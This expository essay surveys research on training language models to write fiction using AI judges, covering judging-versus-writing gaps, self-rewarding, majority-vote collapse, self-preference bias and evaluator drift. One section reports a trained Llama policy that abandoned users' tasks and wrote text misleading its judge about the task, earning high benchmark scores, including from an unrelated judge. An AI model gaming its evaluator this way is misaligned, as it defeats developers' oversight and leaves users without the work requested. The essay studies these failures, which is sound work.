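Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the rubric-trained model when it marked answers against the rubric, and the original model when it judged without one. This suggests that a simple fix is to drop the rubric and reward whatever the judge prefers overall. An overall verdict can draw on anything the judging model absorbed from human writing, including qualities nobody has listed. The fix relies on judging being easier than writing, because the judge has to recognise stories better than those the model being trained usually produces.

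### Is judging easier than writing?

Many readers can tell a good novel from a dull one, but few could write a good one. The equivalent in a language model is the *generation–verification gap*. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) defines it by having a model write several drafts and pick the one it ranks highest. The gap is the average quality of its picks minus the average quality of a single draft.

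With two drafts, the gap is a product of two numbers:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}|\Delta| \times \nu$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the drafts. $\nu$ is the judge's skill, measured by how far its rate of picking the better draft exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If the two drafts differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

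A positive gap is enough for training to help at first. Suppose each draft's reward is the share of other drafts it beats. Motwani and colleagues prove that the covariance between quality and this reward is exactly half the gap, so a small update raises quality.

The same calculation works for any single quality, such as voice. A judge might pick the more coherent of two stories 80% of the time but the one with the better voice only 45% of the time. If the pairs all differ by similar amounts, training on its verdicts will improve coherence and make voice worse, even without a rubric. The covariance rule therefore still applies, and an overall verdict helps only if the judge responds to more of what readers care about than a rubric would cover.

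Checking a sudoku is easier than solving it because the rules determine whether a grid is right, but fiction has no such rules. Motwani and colleagues argue that the gap in difficulty between producing and judging should be especially large in creative work, because a writer has to search for something both good and new. But novelty also makes judging harder, as it did for Spangher and colleagues' judge of jokes.

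In the experiment, two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote several stories per prompt and chose the best by comparing every pair. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen stories. The models' picks beat single drafts even with two stories to choose from, and the advantage was greater with more stories and with the 8-billion-parameter model. This shows that a small model can pick stories that a large model judges to be better, though people may not agree with those judgments.

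In a less encouraging test by Fein and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with the trained judge about model-written stories only 56.4% of the time, a skill of about 0.06 out of a possible 0.5. Some of the shortfall must come from readers disagreeing with one another, but the result suggests that the gap in matters of taste can be small.

The gap can also close during training, either because the drafts become equally good or because the judge can no longer tell them apart. It can turn negative if the policy finds worse outputs that the judge prefers.

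### Imitating a stronger judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested overall verdicts in a set-up modelled on Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments. The gold standard was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their strong judge. It gave each answer to a chat prompt a single score from 0 to 9. Its instructions listed general priorities, such as accuracy and following the request closely, but no criteria for the particular prompt.

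The researchers used about 164,000 of these scored examples to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family to imitate the gold standard. Some learned to output only a score, while others, the *reasoning judges*, write out an analysis before scoring. Most reasoning judges first learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold ones.

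Liu and colleagues then trained three small policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table compares those scores with each judge's *static agreement*, which is how well the judge matched the gold scores on 738 existing answers. A static agreement of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge used in training | Static agreement | Policies' gold scores by the end |
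|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Poor |
| 14B, score only, given rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | Poor |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Poor |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

Static agreement did not predict which judge would work. Judges with agreement scores of 86.0 and 85.9 had opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement in the table failed.

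The likely reason is that the 738 test answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data. Various language models had written them in ordinary attempts to answer the prompts. A policy trained for a thousand steps to get high scores writes very different answers, and a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how it will score those. Lyu and colleagues found much the same with judges of mathematical answers.

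The score-only judges produced the familiar over-optimisation curve. Most of the policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose, peaked and fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths tested.

### Top marks without doing the task

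With the reasoning judges that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which looks like success on a chart.

Liu and colleagues then read over 100 outputs from one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about what the task required and how well the output met it. The gold judge's instructions already warned it to give very low scores to outputs crafted to win high ones. The researchers reworded the instructions several times to target this trick, but it still worked on the judge.

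The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark with a creative-writing section of 250 prompts, in which GPT-4.1 compares each output with one from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%. Of the 28 models listed for comparison, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.5%.

On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, the same policy scored only 39.1%. A careful developer might have taken the difference as a warning. But Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one separately. This policy also learned to deceive, but it scored high on both creative writing (90.8%) and the harder prompts (86.2%), so a developer would not have had the same warning.

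The gold scores stayed high only with judges that had learned GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential and that detailed supervision of the judge may be valuable. Another possible explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold standard may also pick up its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the judge also gets high gold scores. A judge trained only on scores has weaknesses that the gold standard doesn't share. If so, the policies exploited their judges in both cases, and the gold scores differ because the gold standard shared the judge's weaknesses in only one. The researchers didn't test this, but it fits their finding that judges with longer reasoning, learned from the same source, produced policies with higher gold scores.

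These results may not generalise far. The two Qwen policies did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard, so the most striking numbers come from one starting model. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer judge might catch the trick. The training prompts were general chat requests rather than fiction. Nobody ran a formal human evaluation, but that hardly matters here because a reader can see at once that an output hasn't attempted the task.

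### Judges that did improve stories

Three other projects trained policies on AI judgements of fiction and report better stories. Their judges ranged from one that made a nearly free overall choice to one that applied a fixed list of criteria. People assessed the results in two of the projects.

In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues built a judge at Alibaba that reads two continuations of a story, writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence and originality, and picks the better one. Its training began with over 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters gave only their choices, so Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasons. The researchers kept its reasons for about 1,400 pairs on which it agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which continuation came first. They then used reinforcement learning to make the judge more accurate, using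 the remaining pairs and others on which several commercial models agreed.

On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reward model of the same size that gave only a number reached 54.1%, barely better than guessing. On Reddit stories, however, Fein and colleagues found that trained judges did worse when they reasoned first. Those judges had about ten times as many human comparisons to learn from. This is speculative, but written reasoning may help mainly when examples are scarce.

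The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that Li and colleagues had already trained on a large collection of stories. Human annotators compared its continuations with others on 300 new prompts.

| Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a number-only reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
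| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is the best evidence that the judge helped, because reinforcement learning is the only difference between the two models. The win over Gemini is weaker evidence, since the policy had also practised this exact task on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Li and colleagues also used the same training method with the number-only reward model, and annotators preferred the version trained with the better judge 62.7% of the time.

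So training with a judge that disagreed with experts on nearly a third of pairs still produced a policy that wrote stories people liked more. This is consistent with the gap formula, which only requires the judge to be right more often than not. However, this judge was trained partly on expert choices, so the result doesn't show that a judge without such examples would work as well.

### Comparing stories one criterion at a time

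*Rubric Curriculum RL* used a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge, without human preferences or a stronger judge. The judge compared eight stories per prompt in pairs, on one criterion at a time. Training began with whether the story fits the prompt, and the researchers added another criterion every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion counted for half the reward, and the older ones shared the other half.

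Motwani and colleagues defend this design by arguing against overall verdicts. If a verdict weighs 13 criteria equally, a preference for one story might reflect its plot, its dialogue or any of the other criteria. They calculate that when two stories are close both overall and on dialogue, an overall verdict gives only 1/13², or 1/169, as much information about dialogue as a comparison on dialogue alone.

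This is a good argument for separating the criteria for qualities that someone has named. Comparing responses on each criterion gives the policy a clearer training signal about the listed qualities, but it leaves out any quality that nobody has named. An overall verdict can still give an unnamed quality a little weight.

The researchers also tried each of the method's two parts alone. GPT-5.2 compared the resulting stories with the untrained model's on a benchmark called FictionBench.

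| How the judge assessed stories | All criteria at once | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Scored each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Compared pairs of stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Splitting up the criteria added about four points at most, which is a small difference when each evaluation used 40 pairs of stories. On health questions, by contrast, scoring with gradually added criteria did nearly as well as the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects, are easier to score in isolation. For stories, judging which of two is better seems to be more reliable than giving each one a score.

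The method doesn't make any single criterion safe to optimise on its own. When the researchers trained policies on one criterion alone, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. The researchers therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps, and with this full method the policy was still improving after 1,000 steps. Its stories also repeated phrases less than the untrained model's, whereas training with scores on the whole rubric increased repetition and put stray non-English characters into some stories.

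Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of outputs and preferred the trained model's over the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 preferred them 73.9% of the time, which suggests it was a reasonable judge of this model. But the size of the improvement depended on which model was judging. On a second benchmark, the trained model beat the untrained one in 69.3% of GPT-5.2's comparisons and 59.2% of Claude Opus 4.5's. When Claude marked the stories against a rubric instead, the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one (40.0 vs. 40.8).

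Human evaluators compared the policy only with the small model it started from, which had plenty of room to improve. The claim that the method beats ordinary rubric training is based on evaluations by automated judges.

### A judge instructed in narrative theory

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges the literary critic Tzvetan Todorov's theory of narrative, which describes a story as a sequence of stages: an initial equilibrium, a disruption, someone's recognition of it, an attempt to deal with it, and a new equilibrium. The policies had to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story after one event had changed. For example, two classmates who secretly liked each other now secretly hate each other, so they can no longer end up married without some explanation.

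One reward was an overall score from 1 to 3 for whether the new ending was logical, coherent and kept the stages of the original. The other, "narrativity", scored the story from 1 to 5 on how many of Todorov's stages it contained. Gemini 3 Flash assessed the trained models on 1,871 test stories. It gave marks out of 3 for logic, coherence and completeness, and the lowest of the three was used as the score. Before training, the Llama policy averaged 2.08.

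| Judge | Trained on overall score | Trained on narrativity |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus, 14B | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Selene-1-mini, 8B | 1.76 | 2.55 |

Whether the overall score or the stage count worked better depended on the judge. Training on Selene's overall scores made the policy worse, even though those scores had agreed with human annotators slightly more than M-Prometheus's had. Static agreement again did not predict which judge would train the better policy.

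The best scores were 2.55 for Llama and 2.52 for a Qwen model that started at 1.94. Endings written by people averaged 2.81. The gains are sizeable, but only a model assessed them. The human check covered 200 stories from before training, and both annotators were study authors. The measure also covers only whether a very short story makes sense, not whether anyone would enjoy reading it.

### What a high score can establish

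A high score from an automated judge shows only that the policy produces text the judge prefers. Until someone read the outputs, the 89.6% score in creative writing could have come from an excellent writer or from a model that had stopped writing what people asked for. Adding a second judge that wasn't involved in training is sensible but not sufficient, since the deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was such a judge. Testing the judge on ordinary stories beforehand doesn't help much either.

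Reading a few dozen outputs would have exposed this failure in minutes, but it is much less likely to expose a gradual loss of voice, because each story may look competent by itself. Blind comparisons by people, like those in the Alibaba and *Rubric Curriculum RL* studies, are much stronger evidence, and they show that AI judges can improve fiction on average. These comparisons can still miss a decline in one quality, as in case A of the covariance rule.

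Motwani and colleagues partly address this, because their annotators also compared the stories on six criteria and the trained model won on all of them. But a 4-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes that any reader could name, such as incoherent plots, and fixing those may account for most of the annotators' preference for the trained model. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, so results from small models may understate the risk that overall verdicts pose to voice and taste in frontier models.

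## What happens when a model rewards its own outputs?

The judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL* was a frozen copy of the model that training started from. Developers can go further and let the model in training supply its own rewards throughout. They can prompt the model to grade its answers, or they can calculate the reward without any grading, from how confident the model was while writing or how often its samples agree. These two designs often have similar names, but a result about one may be weak evidence about the other.

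### Grading by prompt

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the first design in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one out of 5. Its highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, and training on a few thousand such pairs produced the next model, which graded its own answers in turn.

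| Stage | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Two rounds of self-rewarding raised the model's agreement with human rankings by 3 points, even though it saw no new grading examples. Most of its improvement as a judge came earlier, from 1,630 grading examples that the researchers had filtered against human rankings. Those examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

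The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and answers more than doubled in length, which may account for some of the gain. Blind comparisons on 50 prompts also showed improvement, although the researchers did these comparisons themselves. They expected the improvement to saturate in realistic use, but two rounds are too few to show when that would happen.

The grading prompt was also a short rubric, so the model was still judging its own outputs by criteria the developers had written. An answer earned its fourth point only if it was "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". That is a reasonable requirement for a chatbot's answers, but a ghost story with a deadpan narrator would probably not meet it.

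Yuan and colleagues' loop had no outside correction once it was running. K2, the Moonshot AI model that ranks its own answers, does, because its judge keeps training on tasks with checkable answers. This corrects the judge only on what those tasks exercise, such as recognising that a plausible solution to a programming problem is wrong, and not on whether a narrator sounds false. Moonshot also concedes in its technical report that the rubrics may favour confident, assertive answers to ambiguous questions, since some of the rules discourage hedging. K2's training combined self-grading with many other rewards, so the model's overall quality is weak evidence of what self-grading contributed.

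Self-grading looks most promising when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) tested it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding the combination is hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. Two small Qwen3 models marked their own solutions right or wrong, and their accuracy on the puzzle kept rising. The marks became less accurate around step 200, as the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that were marked right, but grading accuracy then recovered. An instruction-tuned model's accuracy on the puzzle rose from just over 60% to over 80%. A base model, which lacks that tuning, succeeded with only one of the two grading prompts.

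### Rewards without a grader

In the second design, the reward comes straight from the model's probabilities or from a count of its answers. *Self-certainty* measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the output:

$$r_{\text{certainty}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

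Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $U$ gives every token the same probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% at some position, that position scores 0.43. If it gives them 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the position scores 0.05. So the reward favours text in which the model gives one token most of the probability at each position.

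*Majority vote* needs a task with a final answer. The model writes $N$ solutions, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer $a(y_i)$ is the most common one:

$$r_{\text{vote}}(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y_i) = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a(y_j) = a] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both formulas bet that the model's confidence tracks correctness. For arithmetic that is often a good bet.

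### When the commonest answer is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the model answers 16 in 50% of samples, 12 in 30%, and something else in 20%. In a typical group of ten samples, the five 16s each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. The three correct answers each get an advantage of −1, the same as the two other wrong answers.

He and colleagues apply the same reweighting formula as in the covariance rule. If the commonest answer has probability $p$, one round of training carried to its optimum changes this to

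$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β at 1, and each round starting from the previous round's policy, the answers develop like this:

| Round | 16 (wrong) | 12 (right) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

Each update in real training moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. If the labels on the first two columns had been swapped, the same training would have raised the right answer from 50% to 95%.

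He et al. call this *sharpening*. They prove that if the most common answer never changes and every update raises its share, the policy ends up giving that answer every time. Their analysis extends to the confidence rewards, which also raise the probability of answers that were already likely.

Sharpening can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything new. Suppose 40% of a model's individual answers are right, but its most common answer is right on 55% of problems. If sharpening made the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy would rise from 40% to 55%.

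This fits the early part of their experiments. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on the majority vote matched or beat training on the correct answers. Then accuracy on new problems fell while the vote reward kept rising. The researchers tuned four settings across five such rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable recipe collapsed after around 1,000 training steps.

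In one comparison of seven models trained on rewards from a vote among their own answers, agreement between those rewards and the true ones fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. Models that took longer to reach that point also tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. conclude that success depends on how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness.

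The theorem explains the rise much better than the fall. If every problem kept its first majority answer, the model in the 55% example would level off at 55%. Agreement with the true rewards instead dropped below 1%, so the majority answers must have gotten worse, which violates the theorem's first assumption. This probably happened because all the problems share one set of weights, so an update that makes answers agree on one problem also changes the answers to others.

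A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer could earn full reward without doing any mathematics, by answering 0 to every question. Every advantage would then be zero, so training would not correct this. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), majority-vote rewards on science questions helped a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a while, but after about 500 steps the policy was converging on a single output.

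In experiments with existing models, rewarding agreement with the majority vote improved only those specialised in mathematics, and rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. But a small Llama model that had failed with majority vote succeeded after more pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

### What confidence rewards do to the text

Rewarding a model for confidence can make its outputs too short or repetitive. Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Averaging uncertainty over the tokens can instead favour repetition, because a model can be very sure of the next word when it is repeating itself. He et al. saw both failures in mathematics.

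Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems using four rewards based on the model's own confidence. Between steps 10 and 100, these rewards shortened average responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 when the reward came from real test results. The best confidence reward reached 16.6% on a coding benchmark at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that training on test results reached at step 100, but it didn't keep the gain. With the self-certainty reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

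All four rewards in that study correct for length, so multiplying fewer probabilities doesn't fully explain why the responses got shorter. The shrinkage suggests that the model was more confident in shorter responses. The equivalent in fiction might be a story that uses only familiar material, but these experiments didn't measure prose.

### What the theoretical guarantee covers

A more optimistic result comes from *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proves that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model. The proof concerns the second design, although the title recalls Yuan and colleagues' method. That design's reward is the model's own log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, where $t$ counts the rounds.

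Putting that reward into the reweighting formula gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which again sharpens the distribution. An answer that starts at 50%, with alternatives at 30% and 20%, rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two.

The guarantee limits how often the final model lacks confidence in its own favourite answer, $y^*_T$:

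$$\Pr\big[\pi_T(y^*_T) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{F + S}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad F = 1/\sqrt{c}, \qquad S = (1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}\,\sqrt{\kappa_0}$$

Training runs for $T$ rounds with $n$ comparisons each. $\kappa_0$ is large if the starting model gave its favourites low probability, $c$ is the lowest probability of any favourite at any point, and $\gamma$ measures the smallest lead of a favourite over its runner-up. $S$, the part that depends on the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the starting model's uncertainty soon has little effect.

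This expression has no term for correctness or for anyone's preferences, so a model that answered 0 to every question with complete certainty would satisfy the guarantee. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim at an external preference, but the proof doesn't support their description of the process as a safeguard against collapse. The proof also doesn't contradict He and colleagues, because the effect of the starting model's uncertainty disappears during training, but the answer it initially favours still determines where training ends up.

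The bound is also useless for long texts. Even if the model gave each of a story's 600 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole story would have a probability between $10^{-28}$ and $10^{-27}$. Then $1/\sqrt{c}$ would be larger than ten trillion, and no realistic number of comparisons would bring the bound below 1.

Log-probability is a poor substitute for a judgement of style. A model can assign a high probability to a cliché and still give it a lower grade when asked whether it is one. Prompting the model to grade outputs can let that knowledge affect the reward.

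### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority vote works better in practice than the example with 12 and 16 suggests. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. Scores on two sets of competition problems still improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026). Each update adds up the gradients from a batch of problems, and at the batch sizes they examined, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself, and the overall damage depends on whether the errors from many wrong votes point the same way.

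Suppose a batch has 256 problems, and correct labels would each push the weights one unit in a shared, useful direction, for a total of 256. Suppose also that 64 of the votes are wrong, and each adds an error of 5 units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 5 × √64, or 40 units, but if they all point the same way, they add up to 320, which is more than the useful total.

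Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct labels either at random or by a rule based on response length. They then measured the cosine between the expected update from the corrupted labels and the one from the correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, though estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

| Reward | Wrong labels | Cosine with the correct update |
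|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Errors that follow length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Errors that follow length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The second and third rows had the same number of errors, but only the errors that followed a rule misdirected training. In a 20-step run with a larger Qwen model, training by majority vote also corrected some answers to problems outside the training set. The model's most common answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems, and by the end of the run it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

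Training on correct labels still did better, raising the share of test problems with a correct majority from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on majority-vote labels. The runs were also short, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues have explained the early gains, but their explanation does not rule out a later collapse.

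This is discouraging for matters of taste. The voting errors in mathematics cancel because they differ from problem to problem, such as answering 16 instead of 12 on one and dropping a minus sign on another. A judge that scores tidy endings higher probably does so in every story, so a bigger batch won't average out the bias. The size of the harm is hard to guess, though. An off-the-shelf reward model, whose preferences were also shared across problems, still reached a cosine of 0.98 in mathematics, and nobody has run the equivalent test on fiction.

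### Voting on stories

Majority vote can't be applied directly to stories, since no two samples share a final answer. Code already has this problem, because two correct programs may look quite different. One workaround, which He and colleagues list among the published methods, groups outputs by meaning and rewards each one by the size of its group:

$$r(y) = \frac{|C(y)|}{G}$$

$|C(y)|$ is the number of outputs in the same group as $y$, and $G$ is the total number of outputs. Suppose a model writes 16 ghost stories, ten about an inherited house, four about a lost child and two about a haunted photocopier. Each story in these groups receives a reward of 0.63, 0.25 or 0.13 respectively, so the photocopier stories get the lowest reward however good they are.

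In mathematics, an answer is more likely to be right when a model reaches it by several independent routes. But if a model writes ten stories about inherited houses, the similarity shows only what the model tends to write. By the covariance rule, rewarding the most common kind of story improves a quality such as voice only if the common stories happen to have more of it. Common stories are almost certainly less fresh on average. The same reasoning applies to self-certainty, which rewards the model for predictable sentences.

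### When training on one's own outputs changes little

Training a model on its own outputs doesn't change it much unless something selects among them. If 20% of a model's stories are deadpan, then about 20% of a training set sampled from it will be deadpan, and a model that fits the set perfectly will write them at the same rate. In mathematical terms, the average push from a model's own unselected samples is zero:

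$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = 0$$

This holds because the probabilities must add up to 1. A finite sample still causes some random drift. In a set of 100 stories, the deadpan share is typically off by about four percentage points, and repeated rounds can compound the error.

Mild selection may not be enough to change a model's behaviour either. Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on their model's highest-scoring answers alone didn't help, while training on preference pairs did. Training a model on its own writing therefore doesn't always strengthen its traits. The danger comes from a reward that consistently favours some of those outputs over others.

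### Self-preference

Models that judge other models' work alongside their own tend to favour their own, a bias known as *self-preference*. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found this bias even when the criteria were precise enough for a program to check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test.

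In one study, 12 models judged their own and one another's outputs. For each judge, the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed outputs was divided by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If a judge passes 9% of its own failures and 6% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

On code, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, partly because it made so few mistakes when judging other models' code. On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically distinguishable from 1.

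Favouritism is only one possible explanation. A model that misread a programming problem while solving it may misread it in the same way while judging its solution. In either case, a self-rewarding model will reward the mistakes it fails to detect in its own work.

On HealthBench's medical conversations, where many criteria call for judgement, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy, which hints that the bias grows as the standard becomes harder to specify. But the bias was measured against a majority vote of five of the 12 judges being tested, which probably understates it. Some judges also scored their own outputs more harshly than those of other models.

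*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether familiarity causes the bias. Judges from four model families compared answers from those four families, but no model judged its own answers. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from judges in other families. Text from the judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it per token.

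Accounting for this predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a cause. They measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer, so familiarity might explain more than 61% of the effect. Adding human judgements of quality did not shrink the effect, which makes it unlikely that the judges were just recognising better answers.

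When a model grades only its own samples, most of this bias cancels out. If the judge adds a point to everything the policy writes, scores of 8, 7, 5 and 4 become 9, 8, 6 and 5, and the advantages stay the same. Differences in familiarity within the group still affect the advantages. If the judge favors text that it finds predictable, the most typical story in each group gets a small bonus, and an unusual voice gets a small penalty every time it appears. These penalties all push in the same direction, unlike wrong votes in mathematics.

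## How does an evaluator drift during training?

*Evaluator drift* is a change during training in how well the judge's scores track the quality the developer wants. It differs from a judge's preference for familiar text, which can exist before training starts. Drift can happen even if the judge doesn't change. If the policy starts writing a different kind of story, or readers get tired of the old kind, the judge's scores become a worse measure of that quality.

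Two tests help to find out what has changed. In an *anchor test*, the developer sets some outputs aside before training and has the judge score them again at every checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). In a fresh-output test, people compare some of the policy's latest outputs, and the developer counts how often the judge agrees with them. These are the patterns one would expect if only one thing changed at a time:

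| What changes | Reward in the training log | Judge's scores on anchors | Agreement with people on fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs, while the judge stays fixed | Rises, often bunching near the maximum | Constant | Falls |
| The judge, because it shares weights with the policy | Can rise even if the outputs are no better | Shift gradually | Rises or falls |
| The judge, because the developer updates it separately | Jumps at each update | Jump at each update | Rises or falls |
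| People's standards | No sign | Constant | Falls |

The first and last rows have the same results in both tests. A developer can tell them apart by having people rate the anchors again, because people's ratings of these old outputs will change only if their standards have changed.

### A fixed judge and unfamiliar outputs

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward from the model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply.

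*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes correcting the same problem in language models by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current policy is likely to write. Roughly, an answer that has become three times as likely since training began counts three times as much. Retraining after every few policy updates significantly improved summaries and chat answers over baseline methods. This requires no new human judgements, but it can't teach the reward model about kinds of answers that aren't in the old data.

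A fixed judge can also stop telling outputs apart. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and every story now meets nine of them. Only the tenth separates the stories, so if the judge applies it more or less at random, the policy learns from noise. The training log would show a high average reward with little spread within each group.

### What anchors can and can't detect

*Who Drifted* (2026) describes how to build anchors for monitoring AI systems. The developer collects human ratings for a fixed set of items, then inserts one of the items into the judge's work at regular intervals. Since neither the items nor their ratings change, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the ratings must come from the judge. This check is useful even when the developer believes the judge is fixed, because a company hosting a judging model may update it without notice.

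An anchor test doesn't detect a change in the policy's outputs. Suppose a frozen judge adds two points to any ghost story that ends with the narrator finding a small wet object on the stairs. When only one of two stories has this ending, the judge always picks that story, but editors prefer it only 20% of the time. On all other pairs, the judge agrees with the editors 76% of the time. The anchors are stories from before training, when 5% of stories ended this way.

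| Training step | Stories with the ending | Average reward | Average anchor score | Agreement on fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 71% |
| 200 | 25% | 6.5 | 6.1 | 55% |
| 400 | 50% | 7.0 | 6.1 | 48% |
| 800 | 95% | 7.9 | 6.1 | 71% |

The anchor scores stay constant because the judge hasn't changed. Agreement on fresh pairs falls below chance by step 400, when half of all pairs contain exactly one story with the wet object.

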